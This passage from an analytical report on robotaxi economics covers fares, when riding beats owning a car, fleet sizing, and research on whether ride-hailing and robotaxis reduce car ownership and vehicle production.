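| 10 miles | $35.29 | $3.53 | $17.00 | $1.70 |
| 20 miles | $61.09 | $3.05 | $31.00 | $1.55 |

Short rides cost the most per mile because of the starting charge. This may explain why two figures for the San Francisco area seem to conflict. The average Waymo ride there cost $19.69 in late 2025, or $4.63 a mile over 4.25 miles, but Social Capital gives $9.58 a mile. The higher figure probably comes from short rides, or from an average that counted a one-mile ride as much as a ten-mile one.

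Waymo costs slightly more than Uber or Lyft in San Francisco on average, according to a 2026 paper by Truslow and Higgins for the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation in Washington. The gap is wider in the rush hours and narrower on long trips, and Waymo is cheaper early in the morning. In Austin, comparing fares alone makes robotaxis look better than they are, because it ignores their longer waits. Waymo's prices there are similar to Uber's or slightly higher, but in February its passengers waited about 30% longer and spent 45% longer on the trip. Tesla charged much less, but its waits were 120% longer than Uber's.

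Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August at about the price of a "comfort" ride, a tier above the cheapest, according to The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Waymo sells a membership for $30 a month, but Miller (2026), in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, thinks subscribers get little for it.

At the table's costs, an average ride in an Ojai costs Waymo about $8.50 and sells for nearly $20. BCG can still be right that most operators keep fares below operating cost, because the $8.50 covers only the car and its direct running costs, not the expenses its cars share. Tesla's margin is much smaller. A safety monitor would raise its cost to about $2.07 per paid mile, almost exactly what it charges per mile for a ride of average length.

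### When rides cost less than owning a car

A car owner pays some costs regardless of use, such as insurance, registration and most of the loss in value, and others for each mile, such as energy and tyres. Rides have no fixed cost but a higher price per mile. The two options cost the same at the break-even mileage:

*break-even mileage = yearly fixed cost of owning ÷ (fare per mile − running cost per mile)*

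Owning a car is cheaper than taking rides only above that distance. The table uses round numbers of $7,000 a year and $0.20 a mile for a fairly new American car.

| Fare per mile | Where the fare comes from | Break-even miles per year |
|---|---|---|
| $4.63 | Waymo's Bay Area average | 1,600 |
| $2.11 | Tesla's Austin tariff, 4.25-mile ride | 3,700 |
| $2.00 | illustration | 3,900 |
| $1.29 | BCG's forecast for 2035 | 6,400 |
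| $1.00 | illustration | 8,750 |
| $0.70 | illustration | 14,000 |

Truslow and Higgins put the break-even at 6,000 miles a year, citing the transport analyst Todd Litman. With the owner's costs above, that implies a fare of $1.37 a mile, which is below both tariffs even on a 20-mile trip. At Tesla's $2.11, the break-even would be 6,000 miles only if the car's fixed costs were about $11,500 a year, and at Waymo's $4.63 only if they were about $26,600. The 6,000-mile figure therefore applies to cheaper rides than most robotaxi passengers can buy today.

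Many cars cover more miles than that. The International Transport Forum's figure of 30 km a day is 6,800 miles a year, so the fare would have to fall to $1.23 before rides could replace such a car at no extra cost. The cars in Burns's Ann Arbor study covered about 11,000 miles a year, so the fare would have to fall to $0.83. Older cars are even harder to compete with, since every break-even distance in the table halves if a paid-off car has fixed costs of $3,500.

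All of this applies to someone deciding whether to have a car. Once a household has one, it owes the $7,000 however little it drives, so for any single trip it makes sense to compare the fare with the $0.20 a mile it costs to drive. A 4.25-mile trip costs 85 cents in the household's own car, $8.95 in a Tesla robotaxi and about $20 in a Waymo. An owner might choose a robotaxi for such a trip mainly where parking is expensive or when they would rather not drive.

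A household can therefore pass up rides that would save it money. Suppose it drives 5,000 miles a year and the fare falls to $1 a mile. Keeping the car costs $8,000 a year and rides would cost $5,000, so selling the car would save $3,000. But on any given trip, driving still looks a fifth as expensive as a ride. The household saves the $3,000 only if it gives up the car altogether, including for the trips that robotaxis serve badly.

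### The last vehicle worth buying

The fleet-size formula does not account for whether the cars pay for themselves. A private firm would add vehicles until the next one would bring in less than its yearly cost.

Suppose one more car would serve two extra rush-hour trips on each of 250 working days a year, and each trip would leave $10 after running costs. The car would bring in $5,000 a year. If it costs $15,000 a year to keep, the firm won't buy it, and two people will go without a ride each working day. The firm would need $30 from each trip, after running costs, to break even on the car.

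The same rule can be put in hours of use:

*busy hours needed per year = yearly cost of keeping the car ÷ (margin per trip × trips per busy hour)*

With the 23-minute trips of the earlier example, a car can serve 2.6 trips an hour and earn $26. It needs 575 busy hours a year to cover $15,000, or 2.3 hours every working day, so a car that is busy for only one hour each morning and one each evening falls short.

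Live in the Future's cost figures set a stricter break-even test for Waymo. An Ojai costs $33,000 a year in depreciation and insurance, however many rides it gives. Running costs, including empty driving, average about $2.40 per ride, which leaves roughly $17 from a $19.69 fare. The car therefore needs about 1,900 rides a year, or five a day, to cover its fixed costs. A Tesla has lower fixed costs but also earns less per ride, so at Austin prices it would need seven rides a day.

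Waymo averages 16 rides a day per car, well above both numbers, but that average doesn't show whether adding more cars would be profitable. When a firm adds a car to a fleet with idle vehicles nearby, the other cars would have served most of its rides anyway. Only the extra rides across the whole fleet help cover the new car's cost. A firm can therefore have a fleet that is profitable on average and still be better off with hundreds fewer cars.

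Higher peak fares can make a larger fleet worth buying, because they pay for additional cars that have little to do at other times. Without them, a firm would buy fewer cars and leave more people waiting. Truslow and Higgins interpret Waymo's rush-hour prices as a way to raise profits, since a higher fare can't bring out more robotaxis that afternoon, as it can with human drivers. That is true within a day, but over a year the fares also affect how many cars a firm buys.

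### Counting the passengers' waiting time

A public operator, or any owner trying to do the most good overall, would also count benefits that bring the firm no revenue. The two passengers in the example may value their rides at more than the fare. If the difference is $20 per ride, the extra car creates $10,000 a year of benefit for them and $5,000 for the operator, which together just cover the car's cost.

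Extra cars also shorten the wait for everyone else. The table gives a rough estimate of what this is worth in the example city, which has 100,000 trips in the peak hour. Cars drive to passengers at 20 km/h, and each trip takes another 21 minutes. An hour of waiting counts as a loss of $20, and there are 500 peak hours a year. Everyone gets a ride at every fleet size shown.

| Cars available | Idle at the peak | Average pickup | Yearly value of shorter waits, per car added |
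|---|---|---|---|
| 38,460 | 1,150 | 83 seconds | – |
| 38,560 | 1,600 | 70 seconds | $36,000 |
| 38,810 | 2,100 | 61 seconds | $9,900 |
| 39,430 | 3,000 | 51 seconds | $4,500 |

The first row shows the smallest fleet that can serve all the trips. Keeping fewer cars idle would lengthen pickups, which would tie up more cars than the operator had saved. Adding 100 cars to that minimum leaves 450 more idle, because shorter pickups also free cars that were driving to passengers.

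A firm would earn nothing from those 100 cars unless quicker pickups attracted more riders or let it charge more. An owner who counts passengers' waiting time would buy them, because each is worth $36,000 a year to passengers and costs $15,000. That owner would not buy the next 250, which are worth only $9,900 each. Economists argue for bus subsidies on similar grounds, because an additional bus shortens the wait for all passengers.

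In this example, shorter waits justify keeping only about 0.3% of the fleet in reserve. The reserve should be larger in a real city, where demand varies from day to day and idle cars collect in the wrong places. Still, fleet size depends far more on whether the operator serves the whole peak than on whether a pickup takes 60 or 80 seconds. A public owner would also have to count the traffic that additional cars cause, which could justify a smaller fleet.

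### Human drivers for the peaks

If the last cars added to a fleet don't earn back their cost, someone else could carry the peak passengers. Truslow and Higgins argue that human drivers will do this, even after the technology improves. A robotaxi firm has to buy its cars in advance and pays for them even when they are idle. Demand for rides jumps in commuting hours, on weekend nights, in bad weather and after big events. Human drivers already own their cars, and they drive when fares rise and do something else when fares fall. On this view, the cheapest arrangement is for robotaxis to carry the steady demand, like power stations that run all day, while human drivers cover the peaks.

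The paper also proposes putting robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same app, which it calls a hybrid network. This proposal relies on an economic model in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025). The model combines a fixed robotaxi fleet with a flexible pool of drivers, and larger networks dispatch cars more efficiently. In the model, cheaper robotaxis do not always lead to lower fares. If a single robotaxi supplier runs a separate app and drivers leave readily when earnings drop, fares can be higher than with no robotaxis. Only a shared app guarantees lower fares under all the conditions they examine.

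Lyft supported the Eno Center's research with a grant and "collaboration", although the Center says it kept sole editorial control. Lyft runs an app for human drivers and would benefit if robotaxi companies chose or were required to share such apps. Uber, which has a similar interest, proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips on robotaxi platforms during a three-year pilot in New Jersey, according to a Financial Times report relayed in IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Waymo favours high permit fees for new driverless operators, which would burden its rivals.

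The argument could be right despite its funding, and some independent evidence supports it. BCG expects robotaxis to replace 55% to 85% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in rich cities, which leaves 15% to 45% for human drivers. Uber's drivers in California averaged only four to five hours a day in 2019 and 2020, so a driver who works just the busy hours would not be unusual.

The evidence for shared apps is weaker than the paper suggests. Its conclusion calls Lian and van Ryzin's work "empirical", but their work is a theoretical model. The paper also points out that Waymo's cars gave more rides per day in Austin, where passengers book through Uber, than in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix. In mid-2025, each car gave about 36 rides a day in Austin and 17 to 23 in the other three cities. But Waymo's Austin service was only a few months old and had about 100 cars, and a small new fleet in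 a large market will be busy on any app.

Waymo is leaving the arrangement. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo will launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, after ending its partnership with Uber in Phoenix this year. The change also frees Uber to offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta, so mixed apps may survive without Waymo. Waymo's departure makes the two cities poor evidence that hybrid networks will last, but it doesn't show that passengers are better off with separate apps, since the arrangement that suits Waymo may not be the one with the lowest fares.

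Human drivers may also be unavailable at peak times. UCLA Anderson Review describes a simulation of New York in which 13,000 human-driven cars served 93% of requests. As robotaxis took the better-paying work, drivers earned less and some left. The platform also concentrated its robotaxis in the busiest areas, and passengers elsewhere had trouble finding a car. To keep enough drivers for the peaks, a platform might have to hold back its robotaxis at other times or pay drivers much more per trip.

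How much more it could afford depends on the price of a robotaxi. An Ojai that worked only 500 peak hours a year would cost $66 an hour in depreciation and insurance, so a driver with a car at $40 an hour would be cheaper. If the vehicle's price fell to Goldman Sachs's figure of $50,000, it would cost $41 an hour, almost the same as the driver. The case for human drivers at the peaks is therefore good at 2026 prices but could weaken within a few years, which makes it a doubtful basis for a permanent rule.

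It also concerns today's ride-hailing market, which is tiny compared with all the trips people make by car. If robotaxis covered 60% of the peak in the example city, the remaining trips would need about 15,000 human-driven cars in the same hour. Few cities could find that many people willing to drive strangers for an hour or two a day. Commuters would most likely make those trips in cars they already own.

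## How to judge whether households will give up their cars

If commuters keep driving their own cars at rush hour, a robotaxi fleet can be busy all day without any household selling a car. Claims that people will give up their cars also tend to mix up three outcomes. A household may sell a car and not replace it. It may not buy a car it would otherwise have bought, such as a second one when a child learns to drive. Or it may keep all its cars and drive them less.

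| Outcome | Data that would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a car | The same households' registrations before and after the service arrives | People also sell cars because they move, change jobs or get too old to drive |
| Not buying a car | Purchases compared with those of similar households that lack the service | There is no event to record, so surveys ask people what they would have done |
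| Driving less | Odometer readings or travel diaries | A car that covers half the distance is still a car |

The cars people decide not to buy are the hardest to count and may outnumber the cars they give up. *Challenges in credibly estimating the travel demand effects of mobility services* (Wen, Ranjbari and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2018 survey of 4,342 ride-hailing customers in ten US metropolitan areas. Of these, 138 had decided against buying a car in the past seven years and named ride-hailing among their top three reasons. Another 69 had got rid of a car without replacing it and gave the same reason. A study that counted only the cars people got rid of would have missed the first group, two-thirds of the total.

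Registration totals capture both kinds of decision, but they also include robotaxis, so an analyst has to subtract the fleet's vehicles to see how many cars households have. If a city gained 1,000 robotaxis while its households gave up 1,000 cars, the total would not change.

### What happened when Uber and Lyft arrived

Most of the evidence concerns ride-hailing, which is much older than robotaxi service and offers passengers nearly the same thing at a similar price. The largest study, led by Carnegie Mellon University, is *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership, fuel economy* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2021). It uses registration records from 2011 to 2017 and relies on the fact that Uber reached different cities in different years. By the end of 2017, Uber operated in 224 urban areas, about half of those in the country.

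They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. If registrations per head rise by 3% in a city after Uber arrives, and by 2% over the same years in a similar city without Uber, the estimated effect of Uber is a 1% increase. They gave more weight to comparison cities that resembled those with ride-hailing, and allowed for a different underlying trend in each city.

On average, registrations per head ended up 0.7% higher than they would have been without ride-hailing (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.3%). Drivers buying cars to work in could account for the whole increase, even if some passengers gave theirs up. In a city with 800,000 cars, 0.7% is 5,600 cars. The total would rise by that much if 5,600 drivers bought cars and no passenger gave one up, or if 10,000 drivers bought cars and 4,400 passengers gave theirs up.

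Jeremy Michalek, one of the researchers, told Streetsblog USA that the result was a surprise. He had met drivers who bought a separate car for ride-hailing work, and he thought some passengers might become interested in owning a car after trying the service. The article describes the 0.7% as an increase in purchases, which makes it sound much smaller than it is, because the study counted all registered cars, which were bought over many years.

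The effect varied between cities. It was 0.9 percentage points higher in the half of urban areas that already had the most cars per head, and 0.9 points lower in the half with the fastest population growth. The researchers suggest that many newcomers to growing cities manage without a car, which lowers the number of cars per head. When they estimated each area separately, 58 had a statistically significant rise and 38 a significant fall. The areas with a rise tended to be smaller and poorer, which would fit with people buying cars to earn money as drivers. The estimates ranged from an 11% fall in Redding, California, to a 15.7% rise in Gainesville, Florida, but each of those two figures depends on a single arrival and isn't reliable by itself.

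The average is not very reliable either. When the team grouped its data by state instead of by urban area, it found a decrease in car registrations instead of an increase, as in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Ride-hailing also carried only about 0.5% of American passenger trips at the time, so a 0.7% increase in all registered cars is surprisingly large. The economist Jonathan Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, warns that a common form of this method can give misleading results when a service reaches cities at different times and its effects grow over the years. However, Ward and colleagues also ran a separate year-by-year check and found an increase in every year after ride-hailing arrived.

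Hall lists seven studies of how ride-hailing affects car ownership. Two found an increase, three found a decrease and two found no effect. *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility* (Diao, Kong and Zhao, 2021) is one of the two that found no effect. The other, by Pang and Shen, found that the share of households with a car rose by 0.5% but the total number of cars did not change. That could happen if some households bought a first car while others gave up a second.

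Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Hall suggests that ownership takes perhaps three to five years to respond, as households replace their cars or decide not to. Ward and colleagues' data stop in 2017, so they cover at most about three years after Uber's arrival in any city it reached in 2014 or later.

### What happened when they left Austin

In May 2016 Uber and Lyft pulled out of Austin, Texas, after voters rejected a measure that would have let them keep their own background checks for drivers. They returned a year later, when a state law overrode the city's rules. Because the companies left over a legal dispute and not because demand had fallen, Austin offered something closer to a real experiment than most cities do. While the services were gone, researchers asked former customers how they were making the kind of trip they used to book.

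Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas* covers 1,840 people. It reports that 45% switched to a personal vehicle and 3% to public transport, and that 8.9% bought a vehicle because of the disruption. The University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017), an earlier account of just over 1,200 people, reports that 41% switched to a personal vehicle and another 42% to one of the smaller ride-hailing services that started after the vote. It also reports that 9% bought a vehicle.

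The 9% may be a share of everyone surveyed, as the institute's wording suggests, or of those who switched to a personal vehicle, as Wen and colleagues read it. If Wen and colleagues are right, only 4% of all respondents bought one.

Even 4% would mean that ride-hailing had kept some people from buying cars. But the figure is probably too high for ordinary residents, because it covers only people who had used Uber or Lyft and who answered an online survey. The most inconvenienced, who were more than five times as likely to buy a car, had the best reason to answer. Some of the buyers might also have bought a car that year anyway. Robert Hampshire, who led the study, says it can't be generalised even to the whole of Austin.

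Many of the old rides had not replaced driving. The trips people described fell from 5.65 a month to 2.01 after the companies left. This does not contradict the Carnegie Mellon result, because ride-hailing can lead passengers to own fewer cars and drivers to own more.

### Car-sharing and the people who join it

Car-sharing studies report the largest effects on car ownership and are the easiest to misread. In a 2008 survey of members across North America, which Wen and colleagues review, households reported owning an average of 0.47 cars before joining and 0.24 after. In Toronto, 55% of members said they had abandoned or postponed buying a car.

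An average of 0.47 means that more than half of the households had no car when they joined, in a country where 92% of households have one. People who choose to join tend to live where it is easy to do without a car. Some probably join because they have already decided to sell their car, and then credit the service with that decision when surveyed.

Many replacement ratios for car-sharing come from surveys like these. Round-trip schemes in North America, where customers return the car to its starting place, had about a million members and 18,600 cars in 2015, or about 54 members per car. If each member's household had given up 0.23 cars on average, each shared car would have replaced about 12. But some members hardly ever use the service, and the ratio depends on what people recall about why they gave up their cars.

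In *Impacts of car2go on Vehicle Ownership, Modal Shift, Vehicle Miles Traveled*, Martin and Shaheen also tried to measure how many car purchases members had avoided. They asked roughly 7,400 members in five cities whether they would buy a car if car2go closed. Members could only guess, so the closure in Austin is more informative, despite its weaknesses.

Choosing at random who gets the service would be fairer, and Wen and colleagues did something close to this. In 2015 they surveyed staff and students at the University of Washington. They then sent vouchers for Lyft or for ReachNow, a car-sharing company, to a random selection of people who used neither kind of service, and surveyed everyone again in 2017. People redeemed only 32 of the 900 Lyft vouchers and 40 of the 900 ReachNow vouchers.

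With the experiment spoiled, the researchers compared 151 people who had started using such services anyway with 90 who had not. They found no significant effect on the number of cars owned, but the sample was far too small to rule one out. A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

*households per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²*

where p is the average share of households that give up a car and d is the difference between the two groups. Suppose 5% of households would give up a car anyway and the service raises that to 6%. Then p is 0.055 and d is 0.01, and the study needs about 8,300 households in each group.

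The wording of a survey question can more than double the share of people who say ride-hailing affected their car ownership. In the ten-city survey, 5% of customers gave ride-hailing as a reason when asked first what they had done about their cars and then why. When asked directly how Uber and Lyft had affected their car ownership, 12% of the same customers reported an effect. Only 54 people gave consistent answers, out of 207 who reported an effect the first way and 519 who reported one the second way.

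Wen and colleagues trust the lower figure more, because a direct question makes respondents think of the service and encourages them to give the answer that sounds virtuous. Part of the gap may also exist because the direct question offered "delayed purchasing" as an answer and the indirect one did not. Results from two earlier surveys fall between the two figures. In seven US cities, 91% of ride-hailing customers reported no change in the cars they owned, as did 90% of car-owning customers in San Francisco.

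### What robotaxi cities show so far

No study yet appears to have measured whether robotaxis change car ownership. Hall's February 2026 review lists none. San Francisco is the obvious place to look because it has Waymo's largest fleet, but no published survey of riders there appears to include a question about whether they have given up a car.

The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 people from the general population of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that about 5% had taken a driverless ride in the past year, 28% had used ride-hailing and 91% had travelled in private vehicles. Neither account mentions any effect on car ownership, and the survey probably included too few driverless riders to detect one. There were about 64 of them,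 and if robotaxis affected them as ride-hailing affected the customers in the ten-city survey, about three would have sold a car or decided not to buy one.

Registration data also can't yet show whether households will give up their cars. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, by Hubbard's figures. A private car in Ann Arbor makes 3.7 trips a day, so those rides equal the daily trips of about 14,000 cars, less than a tenth of 1% of the cars in California. Even with seven years of data from across the country, the Carnegie Mellon study could measure the effect of ride-hailing only to within 0.6 percentage points. Any effect of robotaxis would appear first in the neighbourhoods where they are most common, so an analyst would need registrations by address to see it.

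*Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, is the best-designed study of robotaxi customers, but it measures rides rather than car ownership. It uses records from a ride-hailing platform in Asia whose customers could request a robotaxi and an ordinary car at the same time. They got whichever was available, so chance largely decided who rode in a robotaxi. This avoids much of the self-selection that biases the car-sharing surveys. After riding in a robotaxi, customers took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform. Rides for which they had requested only an ordinary car rose by 10.2%.

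Some of the extra rides came from other apps. Customers who used several apps booked more rides on this one where it offered robotaxis and fewer where it didn't. But people who used only this platform also rode more. They may have left a car at home, skipped the bus or gone out more often, and the records don't show which. The increase is also small compared with how often a car is used. Someone who took two rides a week would take about half a ride more per week, while a car in Ann Arbor makes 26 trips a week.

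In Los Angeles, ordinary ride-hailing seems to have lost business. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports an analysis by the data firm Gridwise in which the city's drivers have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived. Other causes could also have reduced their work. This finding and the one from the Asian platform can both be right, because that platform offered both driverless and ordinary rides, whereas Waymo competes with Uber and Lyft through its own app. If most of Waymo's passengers used to take Uber, its growth is weak evidence that households are giving up their cars.

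Researchers often ask ride-hailing passengers how they would have travelled without the service. *Potential of on-demand services for urban travel* cites a review in which 40–70% of ride-hailing trips replaced a car or taxi, up to 30% replaced public transport and 8–22% would not have happened at all. Hall points out that asking about single trips can miss the sale of a car. A woman might sell her car because she can now get a ride in an emergency. She usually takes the bus, so when she does book a ride, she truthfully says that it replaced a bus trip. Yet without ride-hailing she would have kept the car and driven.

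### Why people keep a car

A household decides whether it needs a car partly by thinking of the trips that would go badly without one. If it makes 1,000 trips a year and a robotaxi arrives on time for 99% of them, the robotaxi will still be late for ten, and one of those may be a trip to an airport or a hospital. An owned car sometimes fails to start, but a robotaxi is harder to get when many people want one at once, such as when it rains.

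An operator can also withdraw all or part of its service. Uber and Lyft stopped serving Austin within days of a vote, and Waymo stopped freeway trips twice in 2026. A city that wants people to give up their cars may therefore have to guarantee a minimum service, whoever runs the fleet.

Many trips are also outside the area served. At the time of the Los Angeles survey, Waymo didn't go to the major airports or operate in the San Fernando and San Gabriel valleys. Rural homes are harder to serve because there is so little demand. With one idle car per 100 km², the nearest is on average 5 km away in a straight line and about 7 km by road, and it would spend most of the day waiting.

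Rental cars can cover the occasional long trip, but they use up some of the savings. The household in the earlier example saved $3,000 a year by selling its car and taking rides. If it also rented a car for ten weekends at $200 each, it would save $1,000 at most, perhaps too little to make up for the trouble.

Without their own car, parents of small children need a car seat for each ride and have to carry it around afterwards. Michalek thinks this helps explain why ride-hailing took more passengers from public transport in cities with many childless households, though this is only indirect evidence about car ownership. People also keep tools, sports gear and pushchairs in their cars. Bliss argues in *No, Robotaxis Won’t Mean the End of Car Ownership* that a car doubles as subsidised storage where parking is cheap. Status and the pleasure of driving probably matter too, but none of the ownership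 studies above isolates their effects.

Owners have already paid for their cars, so each drive looks cheap next to a fare, and that may be the strongest reason to wait. In the travel-choice model behind Meshkani and colleagues' Toronto simulation, a household with one car per licensed driver has about three times the odds of choosing a private car as a household with one car for every two drivers. This is a rough estimate of how much existing cars matter, because the model's starting likelihood implies that it was fitted to only about 62 observations, and because people who like driving buy more cars in the first place.

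People reconsider owning a car when their lives change. In the ten-city survey, moving house and changing jobs were among the reasons that distinguished people who got rid of a car partly because of ride-hailing. Planners looking for early effects should therefore track households that have just moved or whose car is due for replacement. Most other households will probably not change their car ownership for years, even if the rides are good.

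### How driverless cars could raise ownership

Private cars will gain driverless technology too, but forecasts that robotaxis will replace them often compare a driverless taxi with a car that its owner has to drive. The owner of a driverless car could work or sleep on the way, and send the car home instead of paying to park. Older people, teenagers and people with disabilities who can't drive would have a new reason to want a car in the household.

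Driverless cars could also make second cars unnecessary without any shared fleet. A car could take one parent to work, come back empty and take the other. The household would own one car fewer, but the empty trip would add traffic. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review of 195 estimates, which found that driverless cars would increase total driving by 5.95% on average.

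Owning a car would become more attractive if the car could earn money, as it could under Tesla's plan to put customers' cars into its robotaxi fleet. With rides at $1 a mile, the break-even mileage in the earlier example was 8,750 miles a year. If the car earned its owner $3,000 a year after expenses, the break-even would fall to 5,000 miles. If the software cost $1,200 a year and the car earned nothing, the break-even would rise to 10,250 miles.

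Registrations probably rose in the Carnegie Mellon study partly because people bought cars to drive for Uber. A company that runs its own robotaxis doesn't need those drivers, so it could lead to fewer privately owned cars than Uber did. Tesla's plan would again encourage people to buy cars to earn fares, and more people would do so because they wouldn't have to drive the passengers themselves.

Few simulations assume that private cars have the same driverless technology as the taxis. In the Toronto study, which did, trips by private car fell by only 10%, but the study did not model whether anyone sold a car.

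### What the forecasts assume

Companies in the business tend to predict the end of private ownership. Bliss quotes an executive at Vay, which had just raised up to $410 million, as saying the company was "one step closer to replacing private car ownership". For that to happen, fares would have to fall well below today's, the service would have to cover nearly all of a household's trips, and people would have to count the full cost of their cars when deciding whether to keep them.

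Bliss once believed much the same. He helped launch Turo, a service for renting out private cars, in 2010, and expected neighbours who shared cars to own fewer. He now expects robotaxis to add cars to the road. His evidence is that cars per household rose in several large US metropolitan areas over the past twenty years, despite car-sharing and a long period of cheap, investor-subsidised Uber rides. In New York the number fell by only about 0.11%, and he attributes that fall to tolls, lower real incomes and jobs moving back to the centre.

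Those trends don't show what would have happened without the new services, and ownership might have risen even more. Bliss also assumes that people will treat robotaxis as they treated Uber. That is reasonable while fares are similar, but robotaxis have no driver to pay, so their fares could eventually fall below any that Uber could sustain. Nobody has observed whether enough households would then sell their cars.

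The size of the robotaxi fleet limits how many private cars it can replace, however willing households are to give them up. BCG expects 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035. If each replaced four private cars, roughly what Waymo's current ridership implies, they would replace 1.4 million. If each replaced ten, as in the more optimistic simulations, they would replace 3.5 million. Americans registered 14.8 million new cars in 2020, so even the higher figure is less than three months of sales. A forecast of a large national fall in car ownership by 2035 therefore has to assume a much larger fleet than BCG expects.

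The change could be bigger in a single city. If 35,000 of those robotaxis worked in a metropolitan area with 3 million cars, the same ratios would mean 5% to 12% fewer cars, provided that households gave up every car that rides made unnecessary. Households would probably give up second cars first, because they would still have another for the trips that robotaxis serve badly.

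## How to estimate how many vehicles would be built

A city with 10% fewer cars may still buy nearly as many new ones each year. The number built depends on how soon cars wear out, and shared cars wear out sooner because they are driven much further. In the Lisbon simulation, each pooled vehicle covered 190 km a day, about six times as far as a private car.

Once a fleet has settled at a constant size, every new vehicle replaces one that has left it. If vehicles die of age,

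*vehicles built per year = fleet size ÷ years of life*

If they die of use,

*vehicles built per year = distance the fleet drives in a year ÷ distance one vehicle lasts*

The second formula does not include fleet size. If cars wore out only through use, ten cars each driven 20,000 km a year would need as many replacements as two cars each driven 100,000 km a year. Sharing reduces production only because most private cars rust or become too expensive to repair before they have been driven as far as they could be.

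### The rule applied to Lisbon

If Lisbon's 203,000 private cars last 16 years, the city needs about 12,700 new ones a year. The pooled fleet with a metro drove 4.01 million km each weekday, or 1.46 billion km a year if every day were a weekday. If each vehicle lasts 400,000 km, the fleet needs about 3,700 new vehicles a year.

| Shared fleet | Each vehicle lasts | Built per year | Against 203,000 private cars | Against 123,000 |
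|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with metro | 400,000 km | 3,700 | 71% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Pooled, with metro | 200,000 km | 7,300 | 42% fewer | 5% fewer |
| Unpooled, no metro | 400,000 km | 6,500 | 49% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Unpooled, no metro | 200,000 km | 13,000 | 3% more | 70% more |

The last column uses the number of cars that Lisbon's residents probably own, which need only 7,700 replacements a year. Whichever number of cars is used, the vehicle's lifetime affects production more than the type of service does. Halving the lifetime doubles production, while giving up both pooling and the metro raises it by 78%.

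The example counts only driving within Lisbon. At the published figures, a private car covers about 109,000 km there in 16 years, roughly half of what a typical car drives before its owner scraps it. The rest is presumably driving outside the city. A household that sold its car would still make many of those trips, perhaps in rental cars that also wear out, so the table understates how many vehicles would be built under sharing. The example also uses weekday distances for every day, which overstates that number. If weekend driving were 30% lower, the shared fleets would need 9% fewer new vehicles than the table shows.

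### How long heavily driven cars last

Real cars die of age and use together. Morfeldt and Johansson (2022), in *Impacts of shared mobility on vehicle lifetimes and on the carbon footprint*, measured the combination from the records of 442,395 cars that Swedish owners scrapped between 2014 and 2018. The average car was 16.3 years old and had covered 216,000 km. Cars that had averaged less than 10,000 km a year lasted 19 years, and those that had averaged 90,000 to 100,000 km lasted 3.9. Their model comes down to roughly this:

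*average life in years = 16.3 × (km per year ÷ 14,200)^−0.65*

The pooled Lisbon vehicles would drive about 69,000 km a year, so the formula gives them a lifetime of 5.8 years, or 400,000 km. If robotaxis age like Swedish cars, the more favourable lifetime in the table is more realistic.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the formula. The cars ran on petrol, diesel or other fuels, because owners had scrapped very few electric ones. The formula also predicts that a car driven 95,000 km a year will last 4.7 years, but the real ones lasted 3.9. Finally, part of the relationship between annual distance and lifespan comes from the method itself. The researchers divided each car's total distance by its age, so a car wrecked after two years counts as more heavily driven than one that covered the same distance in ten.

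With the same exponent, a planner can estimate production without knowing the lifetime in advance:

*cars built, relative to today = (total distance, relative to today)^0.65 ÷ (private cars replaced per shared vehicle)^0.35*

If each shared vehicle replaces ten cars and total driving stays the same, the fleet shrinks by 90% but production falls by only 55%. If each replaces four, production falls by 38%. Empty miles make these reductions smaller. In Waymo's latest figures for California, paying passengers were on board for 52% of miles, so the cars drive 92% further than their passengers do. With that much empty driving, production would fall by 32% if each vehicle replaced ten cars and by only 6% if each replaced four, which is about the number Waymo's present ridership implies.

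#### What robotaxi operators report

Waymo's cars average about 76,000 km a year each. Torque News relays a passenger's account of a 2021 Waymo Jaguar that had driven 242,000 miles (about 390,000 km). We can't infer an average lifetime mileage from one car, especially since passengers never ride in cars that have already failed, but it shows that 400,000 km is achievable. The earlier cost estimates for Waymo assumed four years at 120 miles a day, which is only 282,000 km.

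The Chinese operator Pony.ai claims a longer life for its vehicles. China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025) gives the design life of its latest system as 10 years or 600,000 km. The company uses the same distance, which is a national operating standard, to calculate what its parts cost, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). If Lisbon's vehicles lasted 600,000 km, the pooled fleet would need only 2,400 new ones a year, and the unpooled fleet without a metro would need 4,300. But a design life is a target, and these vehicles entered production only in 2025. At Waymo's mileage, a car would take almost eight years to reach 600,000 km.

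The battery may wear out before the car. Morfeldt and Johansson list battery warranties of seven to eight years or 150,000 to 240,000 km, whichever comes first, and a Waymo car would drive 240,000 km in a little over three years. Batteries usually outlast their warranties, and some researchers expect future ones to last more than three million km. An operator can replace the battery and keep the car, so a planner should count batteries separately. If each battery lasted 240,000 km, Lisbon's pooled fleet would need about 6,100 batteries and 3,700 cars a year.

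#### Cars that go out of date

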